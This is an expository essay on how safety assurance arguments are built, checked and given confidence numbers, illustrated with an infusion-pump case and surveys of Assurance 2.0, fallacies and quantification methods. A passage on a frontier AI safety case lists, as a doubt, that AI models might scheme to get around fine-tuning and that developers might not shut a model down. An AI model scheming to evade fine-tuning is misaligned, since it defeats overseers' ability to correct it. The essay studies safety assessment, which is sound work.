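The pump's strategy S1 argues over each hazard in a list, but nothing in the case states that the list is complete. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a decomposition over hazards needs a side-claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards and that the argument deals with them both singly and in combination. For the pump, it is clearest to write this as two side-claims:

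| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| SC1 | Nothing can push the pump above the maximum except a nurse's wrong entry, uncontrolled flow or a software fault. |
| SC2 | If none of these three can do so alone, no combination of them can. |

G1 follows if SC1, SC2, G2, G3 and G4 are all true. Suppose the pump did exceed the maximum. Then at least one of the three hazards must have been involved, by SC1. But G2, G3 and G4 rule out each hazard acting alone, and SC2 rules out any combination, so the pump can't have exceeded the maximum.

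They may not all be true, however. A pharmacist might store a limit of 100 for a drug when the hospital had set it at 10. The pump would then accept rates far above the hospital's maximum, even with no mistake by the nurse, no uncontrolled flow and no software fault. SC1 is therefore false as it stands. The manufacturer would need to add a fourth hazard claim or an assumption that somebody checks the stored limits.

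Even a corrected SC1 needs evidence. Like Gao and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby would look at the method of hazard analysis and how diligently the engineers applied it. But a careful team with a good method can still miss a hazard, so correcting SC1 moves the doubt from the step between the hazard claims and G1 to the link between the records of the hazard analysis and SC1. Graydon says the same of his own example, where replacing "the engineers looked adequately" with "the engineers found everything" only moves an induction that nobody can avoid.

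The move still has a practical benefit. In the original case, the manufacturer could present three test reports and stop. In the repaired case, SC1 is unsupported until somebody supplies evidence about how the team compiled the list, and a reviewer has a specific sentence to challenge.

### Weighing evidence and deciding when to stop

A test report cannot prove a claim about the world with certainty, so Bloomfield and Rushby use logic only to derive claims from other claims. At the lowest level of the argument, assessors judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim. If the support passes a threshold, they treat the claim as established and reason from it.

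Assurance 2.0 cases use evidence in two steps, first making a claim about what was measured and then a useful claim about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate the danger of confusing the two with damage to American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour most. But the figures covered only planes that had survived, so they measured how much damage a plane could take in each place and still return. Planes hit heavily in the engines had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

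Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. In the 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether a test has passed. Suppose engineers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. An oracle that misjudges the changed requirements would have performed just as well in that validation, so the evidence does not help to show that the oracle is sound now. The pump's fault-injection test, which the engineers ran on release 3.1, has the same defect, and adding SC1 and SC2 does not fix it.

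The standard for accepting the whole case is indefeasibility, a term from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The developers must have examined doubts and objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. The case can still be indefeasible if some doubts remain, as long as the developers have examined and consciously accepted them. One such doubt is that a system designed to survive two faults might one day have three. The case does not meet the standard if the developers have overlooked a doubt or have left a known one unaddressed.

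Bloomfield and Rushby present indefeasibility as the condition for ending both development and assessment. In practice, assessors have to judge the search for doubts much as they judge a hazard analysis, by its method and diligence rather than the number of hazards found.

### What software can check

A Honeywell-led team built Clarissa, a prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, on top of Adelard's assurance case editor. The tool can check that the argument has a single top claim, that its parts connect without loops, and that each branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. In Clarissa, when one step establishes a claim and another relies on it, both point to the same box, so the claim's wording can't differ between them.

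An argument that passes these checks is logically valid in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms. It is fully valid only if people also judge every step to be deductive and resolve every defeater except those they marked as residual doubts. The argument is sound if evaluators then accept the justifications and the weight of the evidence, and consider the residual doubts negligible.

A "valid" verdict from the software can therefore mean less than a reader expects. Bloomfield and Rushby count each reasoning step among the premises of the proof, so the software accepts "if G2, G3 and G4, then G1" without checking it. The pump argument would pass the structural check without SC1 or SC2. Clarissa also treats every step as sound until a user attaches a defeater. If there are no defeaters, the reviewers may have been satisfied with the steps, or nobody may have checked them.

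Software can check the content only if the claims are in a form it can process. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), each claim asserts that some object has some property in some environment. The Clarissa team translates the claims of a whole case into logical rules and writes further rules for the qualities a good case should have. A reasoning program called s(CASP) then tries to prove that the case has those qualities. It handles general rules with exceptions by applying a rule unless it can prove that an exception holds.

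For the pump, somebody might write a rule that a test supports a claim only if both concern the same software release. The program could then report that the fault-injection test does not support G4. A rule that independent parts share no components would expose a contradiction if one branch described the stopping circuit as independent and another showed it sharing a power supply with the processor. If SC1 and SC2 were written in symbols, software could also confirm that G1 follows. Each result depends on an accurate translation and on somebody having thought of the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby report experiments in which language models such as ChatGPT did the translation.

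Other tools look for missing support. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez check a company's model of its development process before generating an argument from it. Their program compares the requirements of a standard with the information recorded for each task and role, and flags entries that lack both the evidence and a reason for its absence. They tried it on the development plan for a spacecraft control system. They describe the resulting arguments as free from the fallacy of omitting key evidence, which is too strong, because the program can find an entry for a designer's skills without establishing that those skills are good enough.

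### Fallacies in safety arguments

A fallacy is a faulty pattern of reasoning that can look convincing. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, lists 33 fallacies in eight categories for engineers without training in logic. After finding fallacious reasoning in real safety cases, they combined five general lists of fallacies and removed those they considered unlikely in safety work.

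| Category | What goes wrong | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The author uses the claim as a premise, or defines a key term so that the claim is trivially true. | Circular argument, circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim. | Irrelevant premise, verbose argument |
| Fallacious appeals | The author offers irrelevant authorities, concepts or comparisons as evidence. | Appeals to common practice, improper or anonymous authority, money or novelty; association fallacy; genetic fallacy |
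| Mathematical fallacies | The author makes a common mistake in probability or statistics. | Faith in probability, gambler's fallacy, insufficient sample size, pseudo-precision, unrepresentative sample |
| Unsupported assertions | The author states a claim without evidence. | Arguing from ignorance, unjustified comparison, unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | The author shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds generally. | False dichotomy, correlation implies causation, destroying the rule or the exception, damning the alternatives |
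| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks evidence that it needs. | Omission of key evidence, fallacious composition, fallacious division, ignoring available counter-evidence, oversimplification |
| Linguistic fallacies | Misleading language leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion. | Ambiguity, equivocation, suppressed quantification, vacuous explanation, vagueness |

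Fallacious composition means inferring that a whole system has a property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact. Fallacious division is the reverse inference, from the whole to its parts. Oversimplification means citing results from a model without showing that the model matches the real system.

Greenwell and colleagues left out purely formal mistakes, such as inferring "A" from "A implies B" and "B". They reasoned that such mistakes are unlikely because authors can write purely deductive arguments formally and have a machine check them. They also assumed that nobody writes a safety case to deceive, which is generous because companies that want permission to sell a product have a motive to do so.

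Many of the 33 fallacies would pass a formal check. For example, Greenwell and colleagues studied a preliminary safety case for European airspace, one branch of which argued that the airspace was safe because each geographic area was safe. The author had not considered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next area. In logical form, the argument is "If every area is safe, the whole airspace is safe; every area is safe; therefore the whole airspace is safe." The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false.

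Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, can also remain after an argument is translated into symbols. Suppose "maximum" means the hospital's limit in G2 but the pump's mechanical limit in the bench test that supports G3. If the translator uses the same symbol for both, the proof will be formally valid despite the equivocation.

Bloomfield and Rushby intend the strict form of Assurance 2.0 to exclude most of these fallacies. It makes some of them easier to see. In the airspace example, the author would have to write a side-claim that safe areas add up to a safe whole, and anyone who knows air traffic control would think of handovers. But the form can't stop an author from writing a false side-claim or a reviewer from accepting it.

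### What a formal proof covers

A proof about a program shows that the program satisfies a formal specification. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who stressed that mathematics cannot settle whether the specification describes something useful. Assurance arguments have the same limit, because a machine can prove a claim only after somebody has turned it into symbols, and the proof doesn't show whether the symbols express the claim correctly.

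An example from Graydon's survey shows how much can slip through. Brunel and Cazin translated the claim that a "Detect and Avoid function is correct" into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In the formula, *d* is the distance to an obstacle, G means "always" and U means "until":

G (*d* < *d*min) → ((*d* ≠ 0) U (*d* > *d*min))

The intended meaning is presumably that whenever an obstacle comes closer than the minimum distance, the vehicle does not hit it before the distance rises above the minimum again. A vehicle that misses a wall by one centimetre satisfies this condition, but few people would call its avoidance system correct.

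The brackets are also a problem, because under the usual rules for reading such formulas, "always" in the version that Graydon prints applies only to the first condition. The formula restricts only a vehicle that is too close at every moment, so a vehicle that starts at a safe distance and later hits the wall satisfies it. A theorem prover could verify a system against either version without revealing the error. To find it, someone who knows what the function is for has to compare the formula with the sentence it replaced.

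### Is formalisation worth its cost?

Graydon objects that nobody has shown that formalising assurance arguments improves them. He searched four digital libraries and selected 20 papers that proposed some form of formalisation. Few made explicit claims about its benefits, and none backed such a claim with substantial evidence. He chose the papers alone and looked only at the first sixty results of large searches, so he may have missed relevant papers.

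The drawbacks, by contrast, are easy to see. Operators, managers, maintenance engineers and regulators all need to read a safety case, often years after its authors have left, and most of them can't read formal logic. In one project that Graydon describes, Basir and colleagues generated GSN diagrams automatically from mathematical proofs, and the claim boxes contained strings of symbols from the proof. The researchers themselves found a direct conversion unsatisfactory because it contained too much detail.

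Graydon's survey predates Assurance 2.0, whose design avoids part of this problem. He points out that "formal" can refer to a fixed syntax, to symbols in place of sentences, or to deductive steps in place of inductive ones. An author can adopt any of these alone. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt a fixed syntax and deductive steps but keep the claims in ordinary language, so a nurse or a hospital manager can still read SC1 and disagree with it. The problem returns when a team translates claims for s(CASP), because somebody also has to check the translation.

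Stating side-claims is worth the effort if reviewers find more flaws in a written sentence such as SC1 than in an unwritten inference. This is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by giving one group of reviewers the original pump argument and another the repaired one, and counting how many in each group notice the wrongly stored limit. Graydon called for experiments on formalisation. Bloomfield and Rushby, in support of Assurance 2.0, report "some success" in training several groups of engineers and managers, but no comparison group.

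## Can confidence in an assurance case be given a number?

Two reviewers can both accept the pump argument while one is nearly certain of G1 and the other only fairly sure. Words record this difference poorly because people interpret them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where a misunderstanding over the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. Most people who want a number use a subjective probability, which measures how strongly an assessor believes a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

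This probability is separate from any probability inside the claim. A manufacturer might claim that the risk of a dangerous over-infusion is one in a million per year, and an assessor might be 0.95 confident that the argument for this claim is right. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two figures:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the assessor thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about one in 20,000, which is fifty times the manufacturer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so a redesign that cut the claimed risk to one in ten million would hardly change the total.

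A number might also help a developer decide which branch of the argument needs more work, or when a low-risk product needs no more. But relying on numbers can suppress judgement. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about how its O-ring seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates instead.

### What a passed test is worth

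The calculation starts with the evidence. Suppose an assessor is 0.90 confident that a pump design is safe, and the pump then passes a test that 99% of safe pumps and 30% of unsafe pumps pass. Out of 1,000 such designs, 900 would be safe and 891 of those would pass, while 30 of the 100 unsafe ones would also pass. Of the 921 that pass, 891 are safe, so the assessor's confidence should rise only to 891/921, or about 0.97.

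Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Writing *C* for the claim, *E* for the evidence and ¬*C* for "the claim is false":

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*E* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*E* | ¬*C*) P(¬*C*)]

The likelihood ratio, P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*), measures how much the test itself contributes. Here it is 0.99/0.30 = 3.3. If unsafe pumps also passed 99% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the test would leave the assessor's confidence at 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2022 that a high P(*C* | *E*) may only reflect a high starting estimate. They recommend confirmation measures, which express how much the evidence itself adds. The table, which uses natural logarithms, compares the pump test with a stricter one that unsafe pumps pass only 1% of the time.

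| Measure | Formula | Pump test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | P(*C* \| *E*) − P(*C*) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Keynes | log [P(*C* \| *E*) / P(*C*)] | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Good | log [P(*E* \| *C*) / P(*E* \| ¬*C*)] | 1.19 | 4.60 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | [P(*E* \| *C*) − P(*E* \| ¬*C*)] / [P(*E* \| *C*) + P(*E* \| ¬*C*)] | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The measures can rank the same tests differently. If the assessor had started at 0.50, the ordinary pump test would have raised confidence to 0.77, a gain of 0.27. Eells' measure ranks this result above the stricter test in the table, where the assessor started at 0.90 and had little room to gain. Good's measure depends only on the test, so it still ranks the stricter test higher. Bloomfield and Rushby are content to let assessors choose a measure, since strong evidence scores well on all of them. Each measure also requires a different judgement. To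 use Good's, the assessor has to judge how often an unsafe pump would pass. Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold, so the assessor must make the hardest decision, which is how much evidence is enough.

### Carrying probabilities up the argument

Suppose next that a claim needs ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and an assessor believes each at 0.95. If the subclaims are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no bearing on the probability of the others, the probabilities multiply:

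P(all true) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₀ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Assessors seldom know that subclaims are independent. Without that knowledge they can only calculate limits:

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*₁₀)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*

The lower limit is the sum-of-doubts bound. Here the doubts add up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, which leaves 0.50, while the upper limit is 0.95. To see why the range is so wide, imagine 100 equally likely ways the world could be, with each subclaim false in five of them. If no two subclaims are false together, 50 of the 100 contain a false subclaim. If all ten are false in the same five, only those five do. (When the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower limit is 0.)

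Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both calculations on a small part of an invented safety case for an AI model. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Its three subclaims were about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. They assigned illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for these subclaims, and added some further doubt about the side-claims. With these values, the product was about 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts bound was 0.

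They then worked backwards from a target of 0.95 for the claim. The piece has seven components that need a probability, and each would need about 0.993 by either method. A full case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify figures this high for claims about the future, such as that executives would switch off a profitable model. Their derivation mistakenly says that doubts add up when they are independent. Doubts add up only when no two can occur together, but the bound is correct and doesn't depend on independence.

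Both calculations also give lower numbers to more thorough arguments. Dividing one vague claim into five precise ones improves the argument, but the number falls because the reader now sees five doubts instead of one.

### Different formulas for different arguments

For these reasons Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. In their 2025 report, the formula depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them. The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

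| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | *p*₁ × P(2nd, given 1st) × P(3rd, given both), with 0.89 and 0.95 for the last two | 0.76 |
| Separate situations, equally important | Average | 0.85 |
| Separate situations, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.87 |
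| One covers everything the others cover | Largest *p* | 0.90 |
| Independent grounds for the same conclusion | 1 − the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The last row suits what Bloomfield and Rushby call diversity. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an independent analysis of its text gives 90%, the conclusion is wrong only if both miss the same problem. The doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, and they comment that diversity adds little in this case. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which is absurd, because discovering that the methods share a weakness would not invalidate the tests. The product is therefore safe to use only as a cautious lower estimate.

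Averages need more care. One of their examples divides the possibilities into hazard 1 alone (weight 60%, confidence 90%), hazard 2 alone (weight 30%, confidence 95%) and everything else (weight 10%, confidence 80%), which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. This is right if exactly one of the three situations will arise, but a pump that spends years on a ward will probably meet more than one of them, since wrong entries, uncontrolled flow and software faults are all likely over that time. If G1 requires G2, G3 and G4 all to be true, confidence in G1 cannot coherently exceed the lowest confidence among the three, but an average always does unless all three are equal.

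The same three figures give results from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the row chosen, so the choice of row matters more than the inputs. A developer who wants a high number has a reason to describe the subclaims as diverse.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence directly. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain factor and an arrow to it from each node it depends on. A node without incoming arrows gets a probability, and every other node gets a table of probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes it depends on. Software then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how learning about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

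Suppose the pump passes its test a second time. If the two results are independent once we know whether the pump is safe, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3.3 × 3.3 = 10.9, and confidence rises from 0.97 to 0.99. Now suppose that 30% of test rigs are faulty, that a faulty rig passes every pump, and that unsafe pumps pass only on faulty rigs. The analyst would then draw a node for "rig faulty" with arrows to both results. A second pass on the same rig would leave confidence at 0.97, because a faulty rig would pass the pump again, but a second pass on a separately built rig would raise it to 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby made the general point in 2022 that further evidence adds most when, given the first evidence, it would be unlikely if the claim were false.

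The network in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report models software tests and the test oracle that judges the results. In this network, doubt about the oracle made the tests much less informative. Proceeding only with specifications that engineers had judged easy to test cut the chance of passing a faulty system from 33% to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they invented the inputs. The 33% is also wrong, because in their table a faulty system has at most a 30% chance of passing. Recalculating from the printed inputs gives a fall from about 14% to 8%, so the conclusion stands, but the incorrect figure was printed to two decimal places and went unchallenged.

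An assurance argument doesn't record dependences of this kind, so software can't derive a useful network from it. A person has to identify sources of dependence such as the rig. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building networks only for the steps where subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways.

### Leaving room for "don't know"

An assessor who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 has to give its negation 0.3, even if the 0.3 reflects ignorance and not evidence against the claim. Dempster-Shafer theory separates ignorance from contrary evidence. For G4, the assessor might assign 0.7 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and the remaining 0.2, known as uncommitted mass, to "either". Belief in G4 is then 0.7, and its plausibility, 1 minus the belief in its negation, is 0.9. Some methods for assurance cases use a related scheme, Jøsang's opinion triangle, in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty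 add up to 1.

Dempster's rule combines independent sources. Suppose a second assessor assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The analyst multiplies every share from the first assessor by every share from the second and adds up the products that agree:

- True: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.75
- False: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06
- Either: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The remaining 0.13 comes from pairs in which one assessor chose "true" and the other "false". The rule discards this conflict and divides each of the other values by 0.87, which gives 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07.

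Discarding conflict can produce strange results, as the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one engineer blames a pump failure on the valve (0.99) or possibly the sensor (0.01), and another blames the motor (0.99) or possibly the sensor (0.01). The sensor is the only explanation they share, so the rule treats it as certain, although both engineers thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They think the theory may be suitable for weighing evidence but represents the logical steps above the evidence poorly.

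### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, asked whether such techniques are good enough to help decide if a critical system may enter service. They searched the web and research libraries, followed references and checked the work of known researchers, and found twelve techniques in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. The search was not systematic, but its purpose was to find out whether each technique could fail, not to estimate how many work.

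For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' own example. They then altered it, keeping the original rules and weights where they could, so that nobody could blame the results on misuse of the technique. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for altering.

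In six techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for another. In one example, an argument covered 21 hazards, each with its own evidence. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard from mostly favourable to 0.90 against, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still counted as acceptable under the technique. An engineer who trusted the score might never investigate that hazard.

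Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one then lowered the score to 0.08, making the argument unacceptable, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. Three techniques were this sensitive to how finely the hazards were divided.

Another technique rated confidence in a hazard log with questions such as whether information existed on the competence of the staff. It could give the highest rating to a log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because information about their incompetence existed. In a fourth case, the inventors were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Cutting the 85% to 0.1% lowered the result only to 86.4%, although nobody with so little confidence in the list would be that sure of the system.

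The inventors offered little evidence for their methods. One team compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but had used the same experiment to set the formulas' parameters. Another surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but these were first impressions rather than results from using it. Few of the papers stated what score would justify putting a system into service.

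Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for such decisions, though they did not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They suggested testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test would be slow because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

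### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these criticisms of other methods but argue that Assurance 2.0 avoids them, because assessors calculate confidence only for arguments they have already judged logically sound. A claim with 0.90 against it would fail that earlier check, so good evidence elsewhere could not hide it. For the incomplete hazard list, their formula multiplies 90% confidence in the hazard claims by confidence in the list. The result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85% and almost zero when it is 0.1%, which is far more sensible than 86.4%.

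Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how hazards are divided. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived and expect confidence in smaller pieces to be lower. Their own method allows a better answer. If the original subclaim carries half the weight, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the weighted average stays at 72.5%. The average rises because every subclaim is given equal weight, as in every weighted hazard example in the papers that Graydon and Holloway examined.

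The reply rebuts particular counterexamples but doesn't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. No experiment shows that assessors using the 2025 formulas reach accurate figures, or figures similar to one another's. The earlier check also removes only claims that assessors recognise as weak. If a team wrongly believes that its fault-injection test applies to release 3.2, the argument will pass the check as sound and G4 will enter the calculation with a high number.

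For Bloomfield and Rushby, the decision to accept a case depends first on its logic and on the search for defeaters. Numbers can then help to compare two versions of an argument, find the weakest branch, or decide how much effort to spend on a less critical system. When a regulator needs a probability, such as the chance that a reactor's protection system fails when called on, Bloomfield and Rushby want that figure to be a claim inside the argument, with its own evidence. A reviewer can challenge it like any other claim, whereas a score calculated outside the argument has no supporting argument of its own.

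### Asking experts for the numbers

All of these methods need initial probabilities. Records rarely supply them, so assessors usually have to ask experts, who may answer a different question from the one they were asked. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a standard experiment in which 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but people's answers average 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that people are reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis, which is closer to a confirmation measure. If so, an engineer asked for P(*C* | *E*) may also report strength of support instead of a probability.

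The Delphi method is meant to improve such estimates. Several experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned the instances roles such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave the most weight to instances whose answers had changed least between rounds.

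They first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The model's probabilities matched the frequency of events better than those of the site's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated.

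The team then asked how likely each of eight doubts about the cyberattack safety case was to prove justified. Seven scored between 62% and 73%, including the concerns that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have little incentive to shut a model down. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, scored 19%. Over ten repetitions, each score varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

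Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience. Graydon and Holloway had earlier observed that a method which always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the eight doubts, so the scores can't be checked as the forecasts were. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts, and found that trying to produce numbers was more useful for improving the safety case than for measuring it.

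### Confidence without numbers

Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon had already proposed an alternative in 2011, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, that divides the case in two. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the developer controls them, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to trust each part of the safety argument.

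The author marks a point on the diagram wherever the reader has to take something on trust, and attaches a short confidence argument there. Each one identifies what the developer doesn't know, which Hawkins and colleagues call an assurance deficit, and explains why the remaining gap is acceptable. The pump argument would need all three kinds of point:

| What the reader takes on trust | Place in the pump argument | Assurance deficit |
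|---|---|---|
| An inference | From G2, G3 and G4 to G1 | The hazard list may be incomplete. |
| A piece of context | C1's definition of "too much" | A permitted rate may still be dangerous if it continues for too long. |
| A piece of evidence | From the fault-injection report to G4 | The engineers tested release 3.1. |

Good bench tests can't compensate for the outdated fault-injection test here, because nobody adds the three gaps together. A manager considers each gap separately and must accept it, pay for the work to close it, or reject the case. But reviewers have no common scale for what is acceptable, so one may tolerate a gap that another would not, and neither can easily show which of two cases is stronger.

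Researchers have also tried to put numbers on confidence arguments. One such attempt was the technique that could reward incompetent engineers. Graydon and Holloway counted at least 51 GSN elements that an analyst using it would need to fill in for every item of evidence. They don't claim that qualitative review is accurate either, but they argue that a numerical method that is no more accurate is riskier, because readers are likely to trust "0.97" more than "fairly sure".

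## How does understanding an argument differ from verifying it?

Verifying an argument means establishing that each step follows and that each piece of evidence supports its claim. Understanding it means knowing why the conclusion is supposed to hold and what would overturn it. Neither guarantees the other, because a team can verify an argument that none of its members understands, and a reader can understand one that is wrong.

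Mathematics has the purest form of verification. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which must either belong to a fixed set of axioms or follow from two earlier statements, as B follows from "A" and "if A, then B". A program can check line 900 by searching the first 899 for a matching pair, without any information about what A and B mean.

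Reviewers can't verify most steps in an assurance case without understanding them. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that people believe a reasoning step by understanding the justification its author supplies. But if five reviewers each check a fifth of the steps, every step will have been understood by someone, and there may still be no reviewer who understands the whole argument.

### Each without the other

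On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI developer Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

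A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument, and the maintainers look forward to work that explains its new ideas.

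The opposite happened in 1879, when Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. His method is easy to picture. To free a colour for the last region, he swapped two colours along a chain of neighbouring regions. In the hardest case he made two such swaps. Either swap works alone, but one can break the chain that the other depends on. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood, who understood it better than its admirers did, found the mistake. The pump argument has a similar gap until somebody supports SC2, the claim that hazards that are harmless alone are also harmless in combination.

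### Comprehensible to whom, and in how long?

How comprehensible an argument is depends on the text, the reader and the time available. A nurse may see in five minutes what "too much drug" leaves out, while a software engineer may never think of it. The engineer will get more from the fault-injection report. Neither could grasp a 500-page air traffic control case in an afternoon, though a specialist with three months might. An author can also make an argument easier to understand by rewriting the text without changing the reasoning, as mathematicians now hope to do with the 17 million lines.

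No one can check whether a case meets a requirement to be "comprehensible", such as the UK Ministry of Defence's, unless the requirement specifies who must be able to understand the case and within what time.

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that mathematicians could learn from research on how people understand software, because proofs and programs have a close logical connection. For his thesis in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud while they maintained code. Maintenance is a good setting for studying understanding because a programmer who changes one line has to predict what else will change. A reviewer makes a similar prediction when asking what would happen to G1 if an assumption were false.

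### Must a person be able to survey a proof?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of a long list of map fragments. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these fragments could occur in a smallest counterexample. No person could check the computer's part by hand.

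Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally a proof was surveyable, meaning a mathematician could go through it from beginning to end and confirm each step. Anyone who accepts their theorem also has to believe that the computer worked properly, and the evidence for that comes from experience. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

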